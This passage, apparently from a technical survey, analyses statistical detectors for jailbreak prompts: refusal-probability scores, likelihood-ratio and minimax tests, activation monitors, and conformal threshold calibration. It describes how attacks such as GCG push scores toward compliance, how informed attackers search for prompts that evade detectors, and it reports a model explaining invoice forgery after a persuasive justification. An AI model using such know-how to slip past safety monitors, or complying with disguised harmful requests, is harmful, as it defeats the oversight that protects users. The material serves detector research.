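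Heng and Soh prove a similar result for classifiers that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Their null hypothesis is that the classifier's answer is correct. A common rule is to abstain when the probability of the top answer is too low. They show that this rule is optimal if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. They add that modern neural classifiers tend to be poorly calibrated.

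They also study the gap between the two highest logits, which is the log-odds of the top answer against the runner-up and resembles s(x) more closely. The gap is optimal if, in addition, the other answers together have almost no probability. In their experiments, it generally did better than the top probability. Rescaling all logits by the same factor, a common kind of miscalibration, can change how the top probability ranks inputs but not how the gap ranks them.

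s(x) doesn't need exact calibration either. If a model's odds of refusing were always the square of the true odds, it would be badly calibrated but would still rank prompts perfectly. The ranking suffers when the error differs between prompts with the same Λ, for instance if a model refuses questions about drugs too often and questions about fraud too rarely.

The equation for s(x) combines four premises:

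- **Calibration.** Among prompts that the model refuses with a probability of 0.7, 70% are harmful.
- **Harm as the only ground.** The model never refuses for any other reason.
- **Matching populations.** The traffic has the same mix of prompts as the one for which the refusals are calibrated, and its harmful prompts are the jailbreaks.
- **Complete openings.** The detector's openings account for all refusals and all compliant replies.

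### How closely refusals follow harm

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) collected replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. Overall, it refused 32% of the prompts, while a model calibrated to this mixture would refuse about half.

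A shortfall does not damage the ranking if it is even. For example, a model calibrated for traffic with fewer harmful prompts would refuse less often across the board, which subtracts a constant from every score. An uneven shortfall could damage the ranking. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the model's internal activations. Nearly all of the largest weights were negative and belonged to features that respond to harmful content, so the regression predicted a lower probability of refusal when these features were active. One of these features responds to requests to characterize religious or ethnic groups, and another responds to requests to portray protected groups as inferior.

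If this is right, the model is less inclined to refuse some kinds of harmful prompts than others, and s(x) ranks those prompts too low. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the regression fits poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was 69.6% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, while always guessing "no refusal" would have been 68.0% accurate. Some features also respond to unrelated things. One is active for both requests to write up conspiracy theories and harmless requests to suggest an email subject line, so its negative weight is weak evidence of how the model treats harm.

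Models also refuse harmless requests, for example because they can't open a link, they lack recent information, or the question resembles a harmful one. The 1.2% rate indicates that such refusals were rare for the ordinary instructions in Habibi and colleagues' harmless set. "Sorry" is also a less clear sign of refusal in newer models, since GPT-5 can follow it with partial help, as in the fireworks example.

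A model's refusals may be well calibrated for one population of users, but the score may be used on another. Suppose that Λ is 20 for a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller on a general chatbot. On a service for pharmacists, benign users might ask it 50 times as often, which would reduce Λ to 0.4, but the same model would give the question the same score on both services. A change in the base rate alone would be harmless, because it only changes the constant.

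Developers train models to refuse harmful requests however users phrase them, so a calibrated score would at best give the likelihood ratio for harmful against harmless prompts, rather than for jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak also violates the calibration assumption, since it is a harmful prompt that the model is unlikely to refuse.

### What averaging does to the openings

Computing s(x) requires the total probability of refusing. The probabilities of different refusal openings add, as long as no opening is the start of another, because a reply can begin with only one of them. Prefix Probing instead averages their log-probabilities, which gives the log of their geometric mean. The geometric mean can be much smaller than the sum, and it can rank prompts in the wrong order.

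Consider a detector with two refusal openings of one token each:

| | First opening | Second opening | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5001 | 0.007 |
| Prompt B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The model is 25 times as likely to refuse prompt A as prompt B, yet prompt B has the higher average. The very improbable second opening lowers prompt A's average, although it has almost no effect on whether the model refuses.

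The earlier lock-picking example has the same problem, since the averaged score fell below 0 when the model switched from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately". Before the switch, the two refusal openings had total probabilities of 0.12 and 0.05, and the two agreement openings had 0.04 and 0.008. The summed score is log(0.17/0.048), or 1.26, before the switch and 0.92 after it, so a threshold of 0 flags the prompt both times. Adding "Unfortunately" to the refusal list would bring the summed score back to 1.26.

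Dividing each log-likelihood by its number of tokens also means the score is no longer a log-likelihood ratio. The phrase "I can't help" has a probability of 0.12, but its average log-probability per token corresponds to 0.49, which is not the probability of any event. The averaged score can still separate harmful from harmless prompts, because separating them doesn't require the score to be the log-odds of refusing.

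Summing doesn't help with refusals missing from the list. Habibi and colleagues used a single phrase, "I can't", and added the probabilities of its spellings with a straight and a curly apostrophe. The phrase covered about 88% of the model's refusals. As a score for refusal, its log-probability had an AUC of 0.764 on a balanced sample, so it would rank a refused prompt above an answered one in about 76% of pairs.

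These two figures are hard to reconcile. If 88% of refusals began with "I can't", the phrase must have been fairly probable after most of the prompts that the model refused, and the AUC should have been higher. Habibi and colleagues also calculated which cutoff on their regression's predictions best separated refusals from other replies. In three sets of prompts it was between −25.7 and −28.2, and a log-probability of −28 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. They take this to mean that "I can't" is improbable even when the model refuses, which also conflicts with the 88%. Their software may have measured the phrase's probability at a position where the model would normally produce formatting marks instead of the first word of a reply.

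In theory, refusal and compliance are equally likely when s(x) = 0. Whatever its cause, a cutoff near −28 shows that the best threshold for a measured score can be far from that point, so a threshold's apparent meaning is not a reliable basis for choosing it.

The list of compliant openings is probably even less complete, because compliant replies vary more than refusals. Heng and Soh's result for the gap between two logits would apply only if openings on neither list had almost no probability.

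### The best test that uses only the score

When the premises fail, a threshold on s(x) may still be the best test among those that use only s(x). Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among jailbreaks and f₀(s) the density among benign prompts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test based on the score alone flags scores for which f₁(s)/f₀(s) exceeds a constant. This is the same as a threshold on s only if the ratio rises with s.

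*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) states this condition for guardrails that decide whether to block an AI agent's action, such as a bank transfer. For a given miss rate, a likelihood-ratio test on the score produces the fewest false blocks, and a plain threshold matches it only when the score rises with the ratio. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can do better than the likelihood-ratio test. Additional information can improve the best achievable result but never worsens it.

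Summarizing a prompt as a score usually loses information. A jailbreak in the story template and a harmless request for a recipe might both score −1.39, and no test that uses only s can tell them apart. *Hypothesis Testing* covers the case in which no information is lost. If benign prompts and jailbreaks with the same score are otherwise alike, s is a sufficient statistic, as it would be under the four premises, and f₁(s)/f₀(s) equals Λ(x).

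Suppose benign and jailbreak scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at score s is then exp(s − ½), which rises with s, so a threshold on the score is the best test. The threshold for a given FPR is the same whether the jailbreak mean is 1 or 3, so an operator can set it without knowing how far attacks raise the score. The Karlin–Rubin theorem extends this result to other families of distributions in which the ratio rises with the score.

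Now suppose that jailbreak scores still have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 2. This could happen if the model refuses some jailbreaks firmly and complies eagerly with others. The ratio becomes

f₁(s)/f₀(s) = ½ exp(s²/2 − (s − 1)²/8)

The likelihood ratio equals 1 when 3s² + 2s − 1 − 8 ln 2 = 0, which has the solutions 1.18 and −1.85. A detector that flags ratios above 1 therefore flags scores above 1.18 or below −1.85. Scores below −1.85 are suspicious here because 7.7% of jailbreaks have them, compared with 3.2% of benign prompts.

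This two-sided test has an FPR of 15.1% and a TPR of 54.1%. A single threshold of 1.03 has the same FPR but a TPR of 49.4%. The difference is smaller at stricter settings. With an FPR of 1%, the best two-sided test catches 26.8% of jailbreaks and the best single threshold catches 25.4%. An operator might reasonably accept that loss for a simpler rule.

The loss can be larger when extreme scores are common in both groups. *Hypothesis Testing* uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. If the curve for benign scores is centred on 0 and the one for jailbreaks on 1, the ratio is 2.5 at a score of 2 but only 1.23 at a score of 10. The ratio approaches 1 for very high and very low scores because a score far from both centres is about equally probable under either curve.

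The best test for this case flags an interval of scores. With a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 2, it flags scores between 1 and 3 and lets higher ones pass, which gives an FPR of 14.8% and a TPR of 35.2%. Flagging every score above 2 gives exactly the same FPR but a TPR of 25.0%.

A detector designer cannot assume that the ratio rises with the score, since in some tests hand-written openings and first-token confidence had AUCs well below 0.5. To check, an operator needs enough scores from both benign prompts and jailbreaks to divide them into bands and compare the share of jailbreaks that falls in each band with the share of benign prompts that does. The comparison is least reliable for extreme scores, which few prompts receive but which matter most for a detector with a low FPR.

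### A ratio between an aligned and an unaligned model

Another approach compares the probability of the same text under two models. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, derive such a detector from a theory of why models change behaviour abruptly. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a harmful mode and a safe mode. At first the text fits both modes, then within a few tokens it fits only one. In a jailbreak, the change comes at the start of the reply, because the safe mode always begins with some form of refusal.

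In their theory, the evidence for the harmful mode is the probability of the text under that mode divided by its probability under the whole model. If the modes have weights w and 1 − w, this quantity is

p(harmful) / [w p(harmful) + (1 − w) p(safe)]

It rises whenever p(harmful)/p(safe) rises. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on it is therefore the best test of which mode produced the text.

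Nobody can observe the harmful mode directly, so Li and colleagues used an existing version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned not to refuse harmful prompts, as a substitute. They subtracted the log-probability under the original, aligned model from the log-probability under the unaligned one, separately for the prompt and the reply.

The benign prompts came from a large collection of dialogues and from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. Li and colleagues kept only those that the aligned model answered. The jailbreaks covered seven types of attack. Li and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated judge, to check whether the replies were helpful and harmful. They compared the ratio with two simpler scores based on the aligned model's probability alone, and with a small neural network trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives the TPR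 of each detector at an FPR of 1%.

| Attack | Ratio, prompt | Ratio, reply | Aligned model only, prompt | Aligned model only, reply | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 20.5% | 100% |
| GCG | 0% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| PAIR | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| Multi-turn | 2.8% | 0% | 5.6% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Many-shot | 6.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
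| Prefill | 7.7% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 0% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 20.0% | 66.3% |

Random flagging would catch 1% of jailbreaks at this FPR. The ratio for the reply caught 3% to 10% for five of the seven attack types. It caught no multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages, and no many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples of compliance. The ratio for the prompt caught no attacks of four types.

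Adding the unaligned model mostly made detection worse. The ratio did better than the aligned model's probability alone only on PAIR for replies and only on many-shot attacks for prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may be a poor substitute for the harmful mode.

The choice of hypotheses may matter more than the quality of the substitute. When computed on a reply, the ratio is the best test of whether the unaligned or the aligned model wrote it. But the aligned model wrote every reply in the experiment, to both benign prompts and jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak also makes the aligned model behave more like the unaligned one, which brings the two probabilities closer. They are probably close for benign prompts too, since both models answer those. The comparison is even less direct when the ratio is computed on a prompt, because fine-tuning a model not to refuse teaches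 it little about how attackers write.

Flagging prompts to which the aligned model assigns low probability is also a likelihood-ratio test, against an alternative in which all texts of the same length are equally probable. The test caught 57.6% of GCG attacks, whose odd character strings fit this alternative fairly well, but none of the readable prompts that AutoDAN and PAIR produce, which fit it badly.

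The trained network did far better than any of these ratios, with TPRs between 66.3% and 100%. This may be because it learned from labelled jailbreaks and benign prompts, the two populations that the test is meant to distinguish, whereas refusal probabilities and unaligned models are only indirect evidence about them. A classifier trained this way learns to estimate the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak, and by Bayes' rule those odds rise with Λ(x).

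## What happens when an attack changes the score itself

A detector that flags high values of s(x) tends to miss successful jailbreaks, because compliance lowers the score. If s(x) were exactly the log-odds of refusing, a threshold of 0 would flag only prompts that the model refuses more than half the time, and the model already handles most of those without a detector.

Some attacks lower the score directly. GCG chooses a string of characters to make a particular opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible. Many detectors measure the probability of the same kind of opening, so GCG's objective is close to the compliance half of the score.

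### Refusal that survives a jailbreak

An operator can respond by lowering the threshold. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of refusing a successful jailbreak and a 0.01% chance of refusing a request for a recipe. The two prompts have scores of −3.9 and −9.2, so a threshold of −6 separates them even though the model almost always complies with both. The objection holds in full only if the jailbreak lowers the probability of refusal to the level of benign prompts.

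Some probability of refusal often remains during an attack. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows the first-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B under a GCG attack. "Sure" dominates, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" are still among the most probable tokens. The paper's defence uses a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on refusals of 36 harmful requests, to make such tokens more likely in the first few steps of the reply. Chen and colleagues suggest that this remaining tendency to refuse may explain why jailbreaks lower first-token confidence.

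Detection, however, requires the remaining probability of refusal to be higher than it is after benign prompts. If the model has a 3% chance of refusing a programmer who asks how to kill a process, that question scores −3.5, above the jailbreak's −3.9. Any threshold low enough to catch the jailbreak also flags the programmer's question. The token "I" is also weak evidence of refusal, since it can begin "I'd be happy to help".

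Refusal also returns more often in attacks that fail. In 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones, Park and colleagues found that their margin favoured compliance before the reply began but favoured refusal on average during it.

### A comparison with the model's own refusals

A detector is useful to the extent that it catches prompts the model would not have refused anyway. Mishra and colleagues tested this on fifteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,248 existing requests, reworded to look more innocent or more alarming than they were. Of the 1,712 harmful prompts, 662 used slang, dialect, misspelling or similar changes, 750 gave a persuasive justification, and 300 used jailbreak tactics. Of the 536 benign prompts, 300 were harmless requests that used the same kind of jailbreak tactics, and 236 were ordinary instructions containing a violent or criminal-sounding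 word, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

To make the comparison fair, Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged the same number of benign prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts (about 24) and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

One of the detectors used only the refusal half of a compliance–refusal score, adding up the probabilities of eight first tokens, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I". Mishra and colleagues also tried subtracting the probabilities of compliance openings, but that version predicted the model's own refusals less well on all fifteen models, so they dropped it before measuring detection. The study therefore tests a score similar to s(x), but doesn't test s(x) itself.

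The first-token score caught 31.4% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than the refusals did. It was clearly better on one model, clearly worse on two, and about equal on the other twelve. Its ability to register near-refusals made no difference here.

The table shows medians across the models. "Answered" means that the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Share caught of those the model answered |
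|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% | 0%, by definition |
| First-token refusal probability | 31.4% | 6% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 19% |
| Jev | 66.8% | 52% |

Latent Guard compares the model's internal activations on a prompt with two averages, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. Llama Guard 3 is a separate safety classifier from Meta. Jev, a hosted model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, here whether the prompt meets a written definition of harm.

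### Where the extra catches come from

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Let h_ref be the share of those refused prompts that a detector flags, and h_ans the share of answered harmful prompts that it flags. The detector's TPR is r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans, and the TPR of the refusals is r. The gain is the difference:

gain = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref)

The first term is the answered prompts that the detector catches, and the second is the refused prompts that it misses.

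In an example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the model refuses 320 and answers 680. Latent Guard, reading just before the reply, flags 94% of the refused prompts, missing 19, and 18% of the answered ones, catching 122. It therefore flags 103 more prompts than the model refuses, a gain of about 10 percentage points. The median gain across the models was 7.4 points, which differs because medians of separate quantities don't combine exactly. The first-token score catches only 41 of the answered prompts and misses slightly more than 41 of the refused ones.

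A detector's performance depends heavily on where it reads the activations. When Latent Guard read them at the last token of the user's request, it caught only 22.5% of harmful prompts. At that position, it caught fewer than the models' own refusals did on thirteen models and more on none. When it read them just before the reply, it did better than the refusals on twelve models and worse on none.

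Mishra and colleagues conclude that the later reading works better because it reflects the model's decision to refuse, not an independent judgement of harm. Their main evidence comes from prompts that one model refuses and another answers. A score that depends only on the prompt's text is the same for both models, so it can't match the behaviour of both. They measured how closely each model's score followed that model's own behaviour on these prompts, on a scale where a score shared by both models would get 0. The first-token score got 0.49, while Latent Guard got 0.42 when read just before the reply and 0.05 when read at the end of the request.

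The same pattern held across 38 ways of reading the activations. All those with a value of at least 0.25 beat the refusals, by 4 to 10 points. Those with a value of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and none had a value between the two. Training on more harm labels also made the later reading worse. A simple classifier at that position beat the refusals by 8.2 points after training on 100 examples of each class, but was 2.5 points behind them after training on 2,000.

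A detector that relies on the model's decision to refuse will miss many of the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. When harmful prompts included a persuasive justification, the median model refused only about 5% of them. On the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined more closely, between 366 and 568 of these 750 prompts received an answer and passed Llama Guard 3 and both Latent Guard readings. In one case, a user said a question about forging documents was for fraud prevention, and Gemma-3-12B explained common ways to fabricate invoices.

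Jev caught about half of the harmful prompts that the models answered, which shows that the text of a prompt contains evidence that refusals leave out. However, adding a justification to the requests that Jev had caught in their plain form made it miss 46% of them.

### Answers that were not harmful help

Many replies labeled "answered" are not successful jailbreaks. Mishra and colleagues had a language model audit 135 such replies from three of the models, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitized answers, or refused in words not on the list. The opposite error also occurred. Of 39 replies to persuasive prompts that the list counted as refusals, only 17 were refusals, and many of the rest apologized and then helped in part.

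Much of Latent Guard's gain may therefore reflect the limits of the list of phrases, not of the model. The authors read the openings of twelve replies to harmful prompts that Latent Guard flagged just before the reply but the first-token score missed. Two were refusals worded differently from the listed phrases, about half were hedged or sanitized, and three or four complied outright. So some of the extra detections are real, but twelve replies are too few to estimate what share.

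For the same reason, the first-token score's 6% is not its TPR for successful jailbreaks. That rate may well be lower, because a high probability of refusing is more likely to accompany a hedged or disguised refusal than full compliance. But the study shows that the score adds almost nothing to the model's ordinary refusals on these prompts.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, checked more directly whether the answers were harmful. He rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, from indirect to blunt, while keeping the intent the same. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight sampled replies complied. By that measure, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, 297 drew at least one reply that two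 automated graders both rated harmful.

Karne tested seven monitors, four that classify text and three that read internal activations. At an FPR of 1% on ordinary conversations, each caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. For the indirect wording, the activation monitors caught 66% to 71% of refused requests and 21% to 24% of answered ones. This gap was hard to see from their AUCs, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.92.

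The text classifiers have no access to the target model's activations, so they can't be copying its decision. Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. He shifted the activations of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, by the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of a request, without changing the text. It then flagged all the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. Fine-tuning the classifier on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness raised its TPR on answered requests from 24% to 89%. A detector can therefore flag the same requests the model refuses because of its training examples, as well as because it reads the model's decision, and better examples can reduce this overlap.

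### Signals from earlier in the prompt

An attack can remove the signs of harm from a model's activations at the end of a prompt and still leave them in the activations at earlier tokens. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A string added after a harmful request can change the probability of the reply's first word, but it can't change the activations for the request itself.

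Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, located this earlier signal by copying activations from harmful prompts into similar harmless ones, such as from a request to make a bomb into a request to make a cake. They copied activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers at a time, and some of these copies made the model refuse the cake request. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the end of the prompt. A detector that reads activations across many positions caught over 85% of GCG attacks and over 97% of AutoDAN attacks, at an FPR of 10% on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

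*Before the Last Token* (2026) examines jailbreaks that a classifier missed when it read only the final token. Of the 250 on Llama-3.1-8B, 87 still contained the original harmful request word for word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score for those 87 averaged 0.174 at the final token, but its highest score within the request averaged 0.998.

These results are compatible with Latent Guard's poor performance at the end of the user's request. Latent Guard reads a single token there, after any text an attacker has added, and most of the prompts in that test were rewordings that left no intact request to find. Reading earlier positions helps most against attacks that add text to a harmful request, and less against attacks that rewrite the request itself.

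### Many distributions under one name

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to simple hypotheses, each with a single fixed distribution. The jailbreak hypothesis is composite, meaning it allows several distributions, because GCG strings, story templates and persuasive rewording each have their own. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) treats the hypothesis as composite and assumes that the source of an attack may change during deployment. Its detector monitors a stream of prompts and tests whether at least one known source could still be producing it.

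A mixture of all attacks in known proportions would be a simple hypothesis again, so the lemma would apply. But nobody knows the proportions, and attackers who learn which prompts get through will change them by sending more of those prompts.

A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same or a lower FPR has a higher TPR against any of the distributions in the alternative. Such a test exists in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where the same threshold was best whether the jailbreak mean was 1 or 3. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, note that no such test exists if the jailbreak mean may lie on either side of the benign mean.

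Jailbreak scores can fall above or below benign scores. Suppose that benign scores have a mean of 0 and that an operator faces two attacks. The first is a thinly disguised request that the model usually recognizes as harmful, and its scores have a mean of 3. The second is an optimized string that makes the model unusually likely to comply, and its scores have a mean of −2. All three distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator accepts an FPR of 5%.

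| Test | Scores flagged | TPR, thin disguise | TPR, optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the thin disguise | Above 1.64 | 91.2% | 0.01% |
| Best against the optimized string | Below −1.64 | Under 0.01% | 63.9% |
| Best against an equal mixture | Above 2.08 or below −1.87 | 82.2% | 55.4% |
| Minimax | Above 2.68 or below −1.68 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The first test is a standard detector that flags a prompt when the likelihoods favor refusal. It is the best possible test against the thin disguise, but it catches only about one in 7,500 of the optimized strings. The second test is the best possible against the optimized strings but nearly useless against the thin disguise, so no test is best against both attacks.

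A minimax test minimizes the highest miss rate across attacks, or equivalently, maximizes the lowest TPR. Song and colleagues call this the maximin approach. In the example, the operator gives up almost 29 points of TPR against the thin disguise to raise the TPR against the optimized string from almost zero to 62.5%. An attacker then gains nothing by switching between the two attacks.

As Song and colleagues explain, a minimax test is still a likelihood-ratio test, but against a particular mixture of attacks called the least favourable distribution. Here that mixture is about 10% thin disguises and 90% optimized strings, so the operator plans as if most attacks were the kind that is harder to detect. This is cautious but can be wasteful if such attacks are rare.

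If a third attack's scores have exactly the same distribution as benign scores, every test that uses only s(x) and has an FPR of 5% catches 5% of that attack's prompts. Adding this attack lowers the minimax TPR from 62.5% to 5%, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. Real attacks can come close to this case. GCG's five successes on Llama had an average margin level with that of benign prompts. No choice of threshold solves the problem, so the detector needs information that the score leaves out.

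### A detector tested against informed attackers

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the activations at every layer of the model. They expect a jailbreak to resemble harmful requests in some layers and benign ones in others, because the disguise and the underlying request have competing effects on the activations. A detector that tracks the activations across layers could detect this even if the prompt looks benign by the last layer.

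Manifold Trajectory Kinetics compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. A benign prompt should have low ranks at every layer, because its closest neighbours are benign. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what the layer-by-layer ranks look like for benign prompts and flags unusual patterns. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks.

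Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten attacks against four models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its AUC averaged 0.940 and was never below 0.835. They compared it with seven other detectors, some of which performed very differently depending on the attack. On Llama 3 8B, GradSafe, which uses the gradients that a compliant reply would produce, had an AUC of 0.967 against the AutoDAN attack and 0.065 against SAA.

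They also tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. At thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 5% on ordinary prompts, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics flagged 2% of the alarming prompts and caught 95% of GCG attacks. SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt, caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 55% of the alarming prompts. Three of the other detectors flagged only 3% to 6% of the alarming prompts.

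This comparison somewhat favours the new method. A quarter of its benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the alarming but harmless prompts in the test. Some of its harmful reference prompts came from AdvBench, the source of the requests behind the jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues added alarming but harmless prompts to the other detectors' training data, all seven raised fewer false alarms on such prompts, but the TPR fell for six.

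In a harder test, the attacker knows exactly how the detector works and searches for a prompt that draws a harmful reply but that the detector scores as benign. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, this attack reduced the TPR of four earlier detectors to between 0% and 28%. The TPR of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics was 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

This method is also harder to attack with optimizers like GCG. They rely on estimating how a small change would affect the detector's output, but here the output is a rank, which changes only in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized their attacks against three smooth approximations, such as the distance to the benign reference prompts. A trial-and-error search could use the detector's actual output, so resistance to these attacks doesn't show that the method would resist every informed attacker.

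Zhang and colleagues also report how often an attack both succeeds and escapes detection. They multiply the success rate by the miss rate, which gives 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%, for Llama 2. This is valid only if successful attacks are no harder to detect than failed ones, and the objection to refusal-based scores is that they are harder. If every missed attack succeeded, the figure would be 24%. For Vicuna, the same assumption would raise it from 13% to 15%. Even these higher figures are far below the four earlier detectors' averages of 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna.

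To resist attacks, the method relies on jailbreaks taking a different path through the model's layers than benign prompts do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activations close to those of benign prompts at every layer and still produce a harmful reply.

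## How a threshold is set to give a known false-alarm rate

An operator can control a detector's false-positive rate by ranking the scores of known benign prompts and setting the threshold near the top of the ranking. Attackers can't affect this rate because they don't influence how the detector scores other people's prompts. The method works with any score, even a random number, so the compliance–refusal score doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. For the same reason, the method doesn't guarantee how many jailbreaks the detector will catch.

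### The ranking rule and its proof

The operator collects n benign prompts, the calibration set, and computes the score s(x) for each. The threshold is the k-th highest of these scores, and the detector flags any new prompt that scores above it. If a new benign prompt is exchangeable with the calibration set, the detector flags it with probability at most k/(n + 1). Prompts are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition.

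Suppose nine benign prompts have scores of −9.2, −8.6, −8.1, −7.4, −6.9, −6.0, −5.2, −3.5 and −1.2. With k = 1, the threshold is −1.2 and the false-alarm rate is at most 1/10. With k = 2, the threshold is −3.5 and the false-alarm rate is at most 2/10.

The proof treats the new prompt and the n old ones as a single group, in which a prompt is "high" if fewer than k of the other n have scores at least equal to its own. The detector flags the new prompt exactly when it is high. At most k prompts can be high, because all the other high prompts score at least as much as the lowest-scoring one, and there must be fewer than k of them. Since every ordering is equally likely, each of the n + 1 prompts has the same chance of being high. That chance is at most k/(n + 1), and exactly k/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal.

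Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present this rule as a way to detect outliers. It belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. An equivalent version computes a p-value for each new prompt,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags the prompt when p(x) is at most the target FPR, α.

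The operator has to finalize how the score is computed before calibrating the threshold. If the operator calibrated Prefix Probing on the 30 harmless instructions used in its search for openings, those instructions would probably score lower than new benign prompts, making the threshold too low.

Equal scores, which are rare for s(x), do not break the guarantee but can lower the TPR. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score how likely an email was to be phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores. A threshold chosen in the ordinary way for a 1% FPR gave 4.0% on new emails, while the ranking rule gave 0.8% but lowered the TPR from 93.8% to 87.5%. The 4.0% is probably not due to chance, since the ordinary threshold was set using 1,705 legitimate emails. The ordinary method may have flagged emails whose score equalled the threshold, which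 the ranking rule does not flag. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the ranking rule could give an FPR of about 0.1% or about 1.5%, but nothing in between. At the lower rate, the TPR was 56.4%.

### How many benign prompts a low rate needs

The lowest FPR the rule can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), with the threshold at the highest calibration score. Guaranteeing an FPR of 1% therefore requires at least 99 benign prompts, as *Watermarking* (2026) points out for detectors of marked text, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer prompts, the rule can keep the guarantee only by flagging nothing.

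Checking a finished detector takes a large sample too. A detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 4.9% chance of raising no alarm on 300 benign prompts, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Seeing no alarms on 300 prompts therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of filters for encrypted prompts, reports a detector that flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. That result is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3% on such prompts. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts without an alarm.

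### The rate that one threshold delivers

The bound k/(n + 1) applies to the FPR averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator draws only one set, and the resulting threshold may have an FPR above the bound. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds a detector from it. The guarantee holds on average across companies with different datasets, so it doesn't protect a particular company from an unlucky dataset.

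If the scores have no ties, the true FPR of a threshold at the k-th highest score follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The table shows how far the true FPR can be from a 1% target.

| Benign prompts, n | Threshold at | True FPR, nine times in ten | Chance that the true FPR is above 1% |
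|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 0.05–2.98% | 37% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.18–2.35% | 40% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.54–1.57% | 46% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.84–1.17% | 49% |

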